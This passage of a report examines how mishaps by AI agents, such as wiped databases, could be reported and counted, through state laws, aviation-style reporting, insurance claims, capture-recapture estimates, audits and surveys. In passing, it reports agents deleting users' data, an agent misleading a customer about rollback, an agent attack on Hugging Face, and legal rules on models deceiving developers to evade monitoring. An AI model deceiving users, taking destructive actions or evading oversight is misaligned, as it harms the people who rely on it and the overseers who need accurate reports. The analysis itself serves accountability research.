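| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | Nobody touched the weights and nobody was hurt |
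| Harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | The loss is far too small |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that raises catastrophic risk | The agent deceived nobody, or only its user |

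The rule about deception covers deception of the model's developer, which leaves out the kind users are most likely to encounter. When Replit's agent wrongly stated that Lemkin couldn't roll back his database, it misled a customer, so the rule wouldn't apply.

The damage threshold applies to each incident separately. If each wiped database costs its owner $50,000, 30,000 separate deletions would do $1.5 billion of damage without triggering a report.

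The public can submit reports in both states, but the same definitions apply to those reports. New York's office must review developers' reports and can choose whether to review those from the public.

The thresholds are high enough to exclude even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned the details because OpenAI disclosed them and let in outside investigators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

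OpenAI has since called for a stronger SB 53. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules in response to the summer's incidents (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) advises California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. These changes could well make the next attack on that scale reportable, but the threshold would have to fall much further to cover a wiped database.

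The General Data Protection Regulation, an older EU privacy law, might cover the deletion. It can require a company to report the accidental loss of personal data within 72 hours. But the regulator would record the case as a data breach, and the company might not mention that an agent was involved.

### Why do pilots report their own mistakes?

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects reports of much smaller events, including ones that ended without harm. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Wei and Heim write that it has received more than 2 million reports since 1975.

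A pilot who drifts from an assigned altitude has a reason not to report it, since the FAA can punish pilots who break its rules. The Aviation Safety Reporting System lowers the risk of reporting. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA can't use them for enforcement, with certain exceptions. NASA is also easier to trust because it has no power over pilots or airlines. The FAA also involved the industry early in the system's design.

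The same approach failed on the railways. NASA also runs a confidential system for reporting near misses on trains, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes an anonymised system like ASRS for AI, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. It could collect reports from people who know about mishaps but can't post about them, such as a bank's engineers. Wei and Heim are unsure that this model would suit AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and agents cause harm across many industries that have no common regulator. Another of the FAA's voluntary programmes depends on labour unions, which hardly exist in AI companies.

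Even a widely used system of this kind wouldn't show how many mishaps occur. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA says ASRS reports can't be used to estimate how often events happen or to establish a stable trend. Pilots have more reason to report an altitude error, which could get them punished, than a confusing runway sign. A well-publicised crackdown on altitude errors could also double the reports about them even if pilots flew no differently.

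This hardly matters for NASA's purpose, because a handful of reports may be enough to get a sign replaced. Railway could likewise learn from an AI version that one of its deletion routes lacks an undo window, long before anyone knew how many customers had used that route.

### One system or several?

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, proposes a single national reporting framework. Companies would have to report certain incidents, organisations and individuals could report other incidents voluntarily, and the public and journalists would have a channel too. All reports would follow one classification scheme, and an independent agency would investigate the significant cases. CSET argues that none of these reporting routes is enough alone, and points to American healthcare,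 where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare.

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine industries and are more doubtful that one system can serve every purpose. A reporting system can help an industry learn from failures or hold companies responsible for them, but few do both, because a company that expects a fine has a reason not to report. Wei and Heim suggest that governments with both aims may need separate systems.

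In a case like PocketOS, CSET's plan would let the founder file a public report, while Cursor and Railway each filed one about the same deletion. Investigators could then match the instructions with the lost data. But Railway might be less candid if the same framework could lead to penalties. Separate systems would protect candour but could scatter the evidence. Wei and Heim describe this happening in US cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other.

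Companies would probably submit more reports under a mandate than under a voluntary system. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers acting under a legal duty submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the central database of the US Food and Drug Administration. This suggests that the database would be much smaller without the duty, though it doesn't show what share of all device failures manufacturers report.

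CSET also recommends exploring automated data collection. This is the only part of its plan that doesn't depend on somebody noticing the damage, so it has the best chance of preserving evidence of silent wrong edits. Someone would still have to write a rule for finding mishaps in the data, and in a log an unwanted deletion can look exactly like one the user asked for.

### Could insurance supply a second record?

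Insurance claims reveal traffic crashes that police reports miss, and a company whose agent wipes its database might similarly claim for lost income or recovery costs.

Most insurance for losses caused by AI agents is currently "silent", according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, meaning that insurers carry the risk under cyber, professional liability and general liability policies that they didn't write or price with agents in mind. Some insurers have begun to add exclusions for AI. Policies that explicitly cover agents are only starting to appear, and their terms are inconsistent.

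Silent cover makes agent mishaps harder to count, because an insurer can pay for a lost database without recording that an agent deleted it. Exclusions could make the records worse. If a policy covers accidental deletion but excludes losses caused by AI, the customer has a reason to attribute the deletion to the employee who started the agent. Explicit cover reverses the incentive, because the customer has to show that an agent was responsible.

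Claims pass through their own set of filters. In this example all the percentages are invented:

| Filter | Share that passes | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Wiped databases | | 1,000 |
| The owner has a policy for this kind of loss | 40% | 400 |
| No exclusion applies | 70% | 280 |
| The loss is larger than the deductible, the part that the customer pays | 25% | 70 |
| The owner makes a claim | 80% | 56 |
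| The insurer records an agent as the cause | 50% | 28 |

If ten insurers hold those 28 claims, each has about three, and none can tell much from its own files.

The deductible would keep many of the known cases out of insurers' records. Grigorev and Baude, for instance, recovered their data cheaply and would have had little to claim for. A 30-hour outage like the one at PocketOS would be more likely to lead to a payout, although a policy could also require an interruption to last a minimum time before it pays. Insurers' records would therefore over-represent expensive losses, and they would include a silent wrong edit only if someone found it and could put a price on it.

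*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers pool their incident data, as some already do for cyberattacks through CyberAcuView. It also recommends that they encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, which would help establish whether an agent was involved. The Closed Claims Project is a good precedent from medicine. It collected malpractice claims from many insurers, and the resulting safety practices helped to sharply reduce deaths.

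Insurers usually have a reason to keep claims private, because the data help them set better prices than their competitors. According to the proposal, this advantage will fade quickly for agents because the length of the tasks they can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, a year-old claim involves agents that could handle tasks only an eighth as long as today's agents can. This is a fair argument for sharing claims, but the same pace would soon make the pooled claims an outdated guide to current agents.

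The proposal recommends that insurers exclude losses they can't yet insure, such as those that arise when an AI model provider fails and many customers suffer at once. This would leave a gap in the claims data. If a faulty model update made thousands of agents delete files on the same day, policies with that exclusion might pay none of the claims, so a count of paid claims could miss nearly all of these mishaps.

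Insurance could help measure exposure, though. Insurers need to know how much a customer uses agents to set a price, and the proposal suggests getting this information from model providers. A pool that held both claims and usage data could produce a rate of claims relative to usage for insured companies, which is more than any public incident database can do.

### The case against broad duties

A law could cover wiped databases by lowering its threshold for reporting. The most practical objection is that this could produce too many reports to read. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from healthcare that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If agents had 1,000 serious mishaps in a year and the same ratio applied, a duty to report near misses as well would produce 301,000 reports. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 50,000 hours, or 25 people working full-time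 for a year, while one person could read the reports of the 1,000 mishaps alone in about a month.

Regulators can avoid most of that work by asking for individual reports only above a set level of harm, and for totals below it. A company could report how many deletions its agent product blocked per million sessions without describing each one. A voluntary channel could collect the near misses that people think are worth explaining. Collecting data on harmless events matters because they hold much of the information. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents had caused no harm.

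The reporting threshold has to be clear, because companies will look for ways around a vague one. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that denied having safety defects when the rules about which documents they had to hand over were unclear. One later recalled cars for those defects. In another case, some states' breach-reporting laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then didn't report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

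A reporting duty for agents would invite similar arguments. If it covered only failures "caused by AI", a company could call the event user error, as Amazon did after its outage. A rule that applied whenever an agent ran the command that led to the failure would be harder to avoid.

The burden of reporting is a stronger objection when the duty falls on small deployers. A company that has just lost its database has more urgent work than filing a report, and it may not know which model its agent was using. It makes more sense to put the duty on agent makers and hosting companies, which are fewer and already have logs. Duplicate reporting is easier to fix. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead, once the state has approved that rule.

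Companies also worry about confidentiality, so California and New York keep the reports closed and release anonymised summaries. Withholding individual reports is reasonable, but confidentiality doesn't explain why the summaries should omit how much people used the models. New York's RAISE Act requires aggregated information about incidents but not about usage, so readers won't be able to calculate an incident rate.

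A duty to report can discourage companies from looking for incidents, which is the hardest objection to answer. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so, and it may never start for a developer that seldom reviews its logs. Wei and Heim add that firms sometimes keep fewer records because they fear that an opponent will use those records in court.

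Legal protection for reports would reduce that fear. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. But the same protection could deprive a victim of evidence. Someone in Crane's position might need the vendor's account of a deletion to recover its cost. One compromise is to protect the report but let courts obtain the underlying logs.

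The protection does nothing about a company that keeps no logs. Article 55 deals with this better than the American reporting rules because it requires companies to track and document serious incidents as well as report them. A company that chose not to look would risk breaking the law even if it had nothing to report. But the duty covers only serious incidents, so a company could comply fully without ever checking how many databases its agents had wiped.

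## Can unreported mishaps be estimated?

No law yet requires companies to count the databases their agents wipe, so anyone who wants the total has to estimate it. Crash researchers estimated total crashes using a survey and insurers' records. Epidemiologists often use capture-recapture, which needs only two incomplete lists of the same kind of event.

The method comes from ecology. Suppose a biologist tags 100 fish, returns them to a lake and later catches 50, of which 10 have tags. A fifth of the second catch has tags, so the 100 tagged fish are probably about a fifth of the population, and the lake holds about 500. In general:

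**estimated total = first list × second list ÷ overlap**

Mengesha and colleagues draw on a 1993 paper by McCarty and colleagues on using this method to correct disease rates. The University of Pittsburgh's *Capture-Recapture Methods* describes another study led by McCarty, which looked for new cases of lupus in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 1985 to 1990. The researchers compared a university databank with the records of rheumatologists and hospitals, and estimated that they had found 85% of cases.

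The method can also work from much less complete lists. In France, researchers estimated that 116 cases of meningitis were associated with one vaccine from 1991 to 1993, although their two lists included only about 24 and 27 of those cases (21% and 23%). These figures imply that only five or six cases were on both lists, so one wrong match could have shifted the estimate by about 20 cases.

### What the formula assumes

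For agents, the two lists might be support tickets and public posts. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives four conditions for a two-list estimate, and agent mishaps could break all of them:

| Condition | How tickets and posts could break it |
|---|---|
| Both lists cover the same fixed set of events | A user files a ticket in December and posts in January, after the count has closed |
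| Researchers can match the records correctly | The ticket is under a company's name and the post under a nickname |
| Being on one list doesn't change the chance of being on the other | A customer posts because nobody answered the ticket |
| Every event has the same chance of being on a given list | A wiped database is likelier than a wrong price to reach both |

Unequal chances are probably the hardest problem to avoid. Suppose agents cause 500 mishaps, of which 100 are severe and 400 mild:

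| | Severe | Mild | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishaps | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Chance of a support ticket | 0.5 | 0.025 | |
| Chance of a public post | 0.3 | 0.025 | |
| Expected tickets | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Expected posts | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Expected on both lists | 15 | 0.25 | about 15 |

The formula gives 60 × 40 ÷ 15 = 160, less than a third of the true number.

In this example, nobody posts because of a ticket. The lists are independent among severe mishaps and among mild ones, but they become dependent when a researcher combines the two groups. A mishap with a ticket is probably severe, so it has about a 25% chance of a post, compared with 8% for mishaps in general. As a result, the lists share 15 mishaps instead of the 5 or so expected from independent lists of this size, which cuts the estimate to a third of what independent lists would give.

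Disease researchers also face this problem. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that doctors are more likely to report severe cases, and that this kind of dependence between lists makes estimates too low. In *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, the researchers expected milder cases of whooping cough to be missing more often, so they chose a formula designed to give a lower bound. The estimate of 160 could also serve as a lower bound, and it is a better one than the 85 mishaps on the two lists.

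But capture-recapture can also overestimate the total. Suppose there are only 100 mishaps, all severe, and half the victims file a ticket. Most of those who file get their data back and say no more, so only 10% of them post about the mishap, compared with 50% of the other victims. The lists again hold 50 and 30 mishaps but share only 5, so the formula gives 300, which is three times the true number and can't be treated as a minimum.

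### Can better lists fix it?

One fix is to estimate each level of severity separately. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) relies on a similar, weaker assumption that two lists are independent only among similar cases. For the severe mishaps, this gives the correct total, since 50 × 30 ÷ 15 = 100.

It fails for mild mishaps because there is too little data. The two lists of 10 have a 78% chance of sharing no mishaps, in which case the formula would divide by zero. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses an adjusted formula that adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end. This avoids the division by zero but gives only 11 × 11 ÷ 1 − 1 = 120 mild mishaps instead of 400. With 100 times as many mishaps, the mild lists would share about 25 and the estimate would be much better, provided both lists recorded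 severity the same way.

*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists of cases, because the dependence between two lists can't be measured from those lists alone. Even with three lists, an estimate still requires an assumption about the cases that appear on none of them. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that models can fit the recorded cases equally well and still give arbitrarily different totals.

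The invented example has 45 mishaps with only a ticket, 25 with only a post and 15 with both. An odds ratio measures how strongly the lists depend on each other, and it equals 1 if they are independent. Each of these assumptions fits the 85 known mishaps exactly:

| Assumed odds ratio | Mishaps on neither list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 160 |
| 5.5 | about 415 | about 500 |
| 20 | 1,500 | 1,585 |

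A researcher would need evidence from outside the lists to choose between the rows. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise against publishing an estimate if nobody can justify the assumption behind it. That advice seems right for tickets and posts for now, except perhaps when the estimate is presented as a cautious minimum.

Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicate candidates while building their registry, but they decline to use the duplicates to estimate how many events nobody disclosed, because their sources overlap and were not a random sample. Their 17 kinds of source include both the press and incident databases, which take many of their cases from the press, so a duplicate may show only that one source copied another. Heavy copying would make an estimate of missing events based on overlap too low.

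Capture-recapture works better when its lists miss actions for different reasons. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on agents' actions in a system whose logging software repeatedly lost records. When the estimate combined the logs with a separate record of the system's final state, its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. When it used only two activity logs, which lost records in the same outages, the interval contained the true number in only 10. In related tests with simulated losses, nothing in the output showed when an estimate had failed.

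Theodoro's experiment used one test system and counted actions, not mishaps. Still, it suggests that comparing support tickets with a hosting company's deletion records would work better than comparing them with public posts. Tickets and posts both depend on somebody noticing the damage. A wrong edit that nobody notices appears in neither, so the overlap between them can't be used to estimate how many such edits there are.

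### Auditing a random sample of sessions

A more direct method is to randomly sample a month's agent sessions, including those nobody complained about. Reviewers would compare each user's request with the agent's actions and the files left afterward, and ask the user if the log was unclear. Multiplying the share of sampled sessions that had a mishap by the total number of sessions that month estimates how many sessions had one, without relying on anyone to report it.

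Unreported mishaps are hard to estimate mainly because mishaps are rare. If one session in 10,000 contains a mishap, a sample of 1,000 sessions has a 90% chance of containing none. Finding none shows only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, a bound 30 times the true rate.

Auditors can save work by reviewing a larger share of the sessions that safety systems have flagged. They still need a random sample of the rest, as in this invented audit:

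| | Sessions | Reviewed | Mishaps found | Estimated mishaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 500 | 30 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 995,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 199 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,500 | 32 | about 500 |

The two mishaps found in unflagged sessions scale up to an estimate of about 199, but from sampling error alone, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 720. The range is wide, but an audit of only flagged sessions would have missed these mishaps.

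A provider would probably have a model read the sessions first. If the model wrongly reported a mishap in one harmless session in 1,000, it would produce about 10 false alarms among the 10,000 unflagged sessions, compared with 2 real mishaps. People could check every alarm, but they would not see the mishaps the model overlooked. They would also disagree about some cases, as the two experts who rated posts for *Scheming in the wild* did.

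Providers are best placed to run such an audit, although a large deployer could audit its own agents, and so could an outside auditor with access to the logs. Anthropic has published the two parts of the design separately. It sampled tool calls at random without measuring harm, and it measured harm only in flagged sessions. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning is closer to what an audit would produce. Mengesha and colleagues report that OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change figures for such rare events.

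### Asking users and deployers

A survey can include mishaps that several companies' logs record only in part. It would ask a random sample of people who use agents whether, in the past month, an agent had deleted, changed or sent something against their wishes, what they lost as a result and whom they told. Researchers could use the answers to estimate the number of mishaps that people notice and the share reported to each channel, as the national crash survey did for police and insurers.

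Suppose 40 of 2,000 users surveyed report noticing a mishap in the past month. If 10 million people use agents, that implies about 200,000 noticed mishaps that month, with a margin of error of about 60,000. If 300 cases from the same month became public, they would be about 0.15% of noticed mishaps. The survey could not measure that share directly, because a sample with 40 victims would probably include nobody whose case had become public.

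Faulty memory can add more error than this margin suggests. If 1% of the people without a mishap that month wrongly reported one, perhaps one from an earlier month, they would supply about 20 of the 40 positive answers. Interviewers can reduce this error by asking for the date and some evidence, but the survey will still miss damage that the user never noticed.

A survey of deployers has a further problem, because the person who answers for a company may not know what happened on 500 colleagues' computers. Sampling employees and keeping their answers from their employer would be safer. A university or a national statistics office could run the survey more credibly than a provider, although the provider has the customer list needed to draw a random sample.

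Surveys by companies that sell agent security deserve much more suspicion. A typical headline figure would be the share of firms that have had an "agent incident". If a firm runs 1,000 agent sessions a month and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mishap, the firm has a 70% chance of at least one mishap in a year. A survey could therefore correctly report that 70% of firms have had an agent incident even if 99.99% of sessions went fine. The figure would be higher still if the survey counted blocked commands or recruited firms already worried about security. Unless readers know the exact question, how the vendor found its respondents and how much those respondents use agents, they can learn almost nothing about risk from such a percentage.

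Users decide whether to press a button for reporting problems, so the reports it collects are not a representative sample. Dai and colleagues propose collecting such reports systematically, through the provider, an organisation that uses the system or an independent body. In their example, staff at a hospital that uses AI to write up appointments would submit the AI's text with their own corrections. This could reveal silent errors that nobody would post about, and might also get them fixed. But Dai and colleagues accept that reports can't establish how common a problem is without real data on usage.

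### Planting test events

A company can also measure how much a channel misses by sending it events whose number is known. Statisticians call this plant-capture. Suppose testers plant 200 unwanted deletions in a month's session records and the company's monitoring finds 50 of them, or 25%. If it also finds 30 genuine deletions, the estimated total is:

**30 ÷ 0.25 = 120**

With 200 planted events, the true detection rate could reasonably be between 19% and 31%. Dividing the 30 detected mishaps by those rates gives a total that could be between about 97 and 158. This range doesn't account for chance variation in the number detected.

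Two tests from 2026 used this design. One used dangerous commands in Anthropic's permission prompts, and the other used artificial attacks that Apollo Research inserted into coding records. Each measured one step well, but neither was meant to estimate how many mishaps reach the public.

Dividing the number of real mishaps found by the share of planted ones found works only if the planted mishaps are as hard to find as the real ones. Testers can plant only the failures they think of, and a deleted test database is easier to design than a subtle mistake in a contract. Suppose monitoring finds 30 real mishaps and 25% of the planted ones. The estimated total is 120, but if monitoring finds only 5% of real mishaps, the true total is 600.

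Some channels are also unsuitable for planting. A provider can send fictional complaints to its own support desk to see how many the staff record as agent mishaps, if managers agree beforehand. But publishing invented disasters to see whether journalists pick them up would contaminate the databases that researchers want to correct. Planting is best for testing monitors and support desks. It can't show whether a real victim would complain, so a survey is better for finding out what victims do.

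### When can a trend be trusted?

Researchers may not need to know the total number of mishaps to tell whether they are becoming more common. An unknown reporting probability cancels out of a trend if it stays constant, and Mengesha and colleagues add that the measurement method must stay constant too.

A stable reporting rate is much harder to assume when almost no incidents are counted. The 4.9-fold rise in *Scheming in the wild* could come entirely from increased reporting if the share of incidents that became visible on X grew from 0.1% to 0.49%. More than 99.5% of incidents would still be missing, so hardly anyone would notice the change. But police already record about two-thirds of US injury crashes. If that count doubled under the same rules, better reporting alone could not explain it.

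Medicine has good evidence that reporting can change suddenly. According to *Thyroxine* (2010), about 70,000 New Zealanders were taking the thyroid drug Eltroxin when its maker moved production from Canada to Germany in 2007. The German tablets looked different and had new inert ingredients, but the same active ingredient. *Adverse Events Following a Medication Change* reports that extensive testing found the correct dose and only the stated binding agents.

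New Zealand's monitoring centre had received 14 reports naming the active ingredient as a suspect since 1973. It received its first complaint about the new tablets on 8 October 2007 and had 663 by 31 August 2008, according to Medsafe, the country's medicines regulator. Of these, 622 arrived after newspapers and television covered patients' concerns in mid-June, as the rate rose from about 5 reports a month to about 250.

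The coverage alarmed people, but regional newspapers and politicians also published instructions for contacting the monitoring centre, as *the problem with new drugs on the market* (2018) describes. Many reports then came directly from patients, which was very rare in New Zealand. An agent mishap that goes viral could have the same effect if articles about it told readers where to submit their own cases.

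A similar surge followed a change of formula for the thyroid drug Levothyrox in France in 2017. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects that year, 42% of all those collected, and researchers in Nice found no pharmacological explanation.

Publicity can cause symptoms as well as reports of them. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) studied a switch of 45,000 New Zealand patients to another version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. The monitoring centre received 6 reports a month before any coverage, and about 79 a month while television was covering the story. The researchers attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects feel worse or blame the drug for ordinary symptoms. But they cite estimates that fewer than 10%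 of adverse reactions reach national databases, so increased reporting alone could produce a more than tenfold rise.

The explanation would be a little simpler for agents, because reading about PocketOS can't make somebody else's agent delete a database. It could, however, lead people to blame an agent for files that disappeared for another reason.

A rise in reports of drug side effects is also harder to interpret when more people are taking the drug. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* found that reports of suicidality linked to weight-loss drugs were concentrated in recent years, when regulators were reviewing the risk and the media were covering it. The number of people taking the newer weight-loss drugs was also rising quickly.

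Comparing a publicised problem with a less publicised one can help estimate how much publicity affects reporting. Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues (2026), in *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks*, restricted their analysis to reports about semaglutide and two other diabetes drugs. MacKrill and colleagues compared symptoms instead. Monthly reports of suicidal thoughts, which television had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24, but reports of dizziness, which it had not mentioned, also rose, from 0.2 to 7. If publicity about deleted databases also encouraged people to report unwanted emails, comparing the two kinds of report would understate its effect.

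Measuring the reporting probability repeatedly would be better. Suppose support tickets about agents double in a year, and the same random survey, run in both years, finds that the share of victims who contacted support rose from 40% to 60%. The number of noticed mishaps then rose by only about a third (2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33). People may exaggerate how often they complain, so both percentages could be too high, but the estimated trend would still be right if they exaggerated by the same proportion each year.
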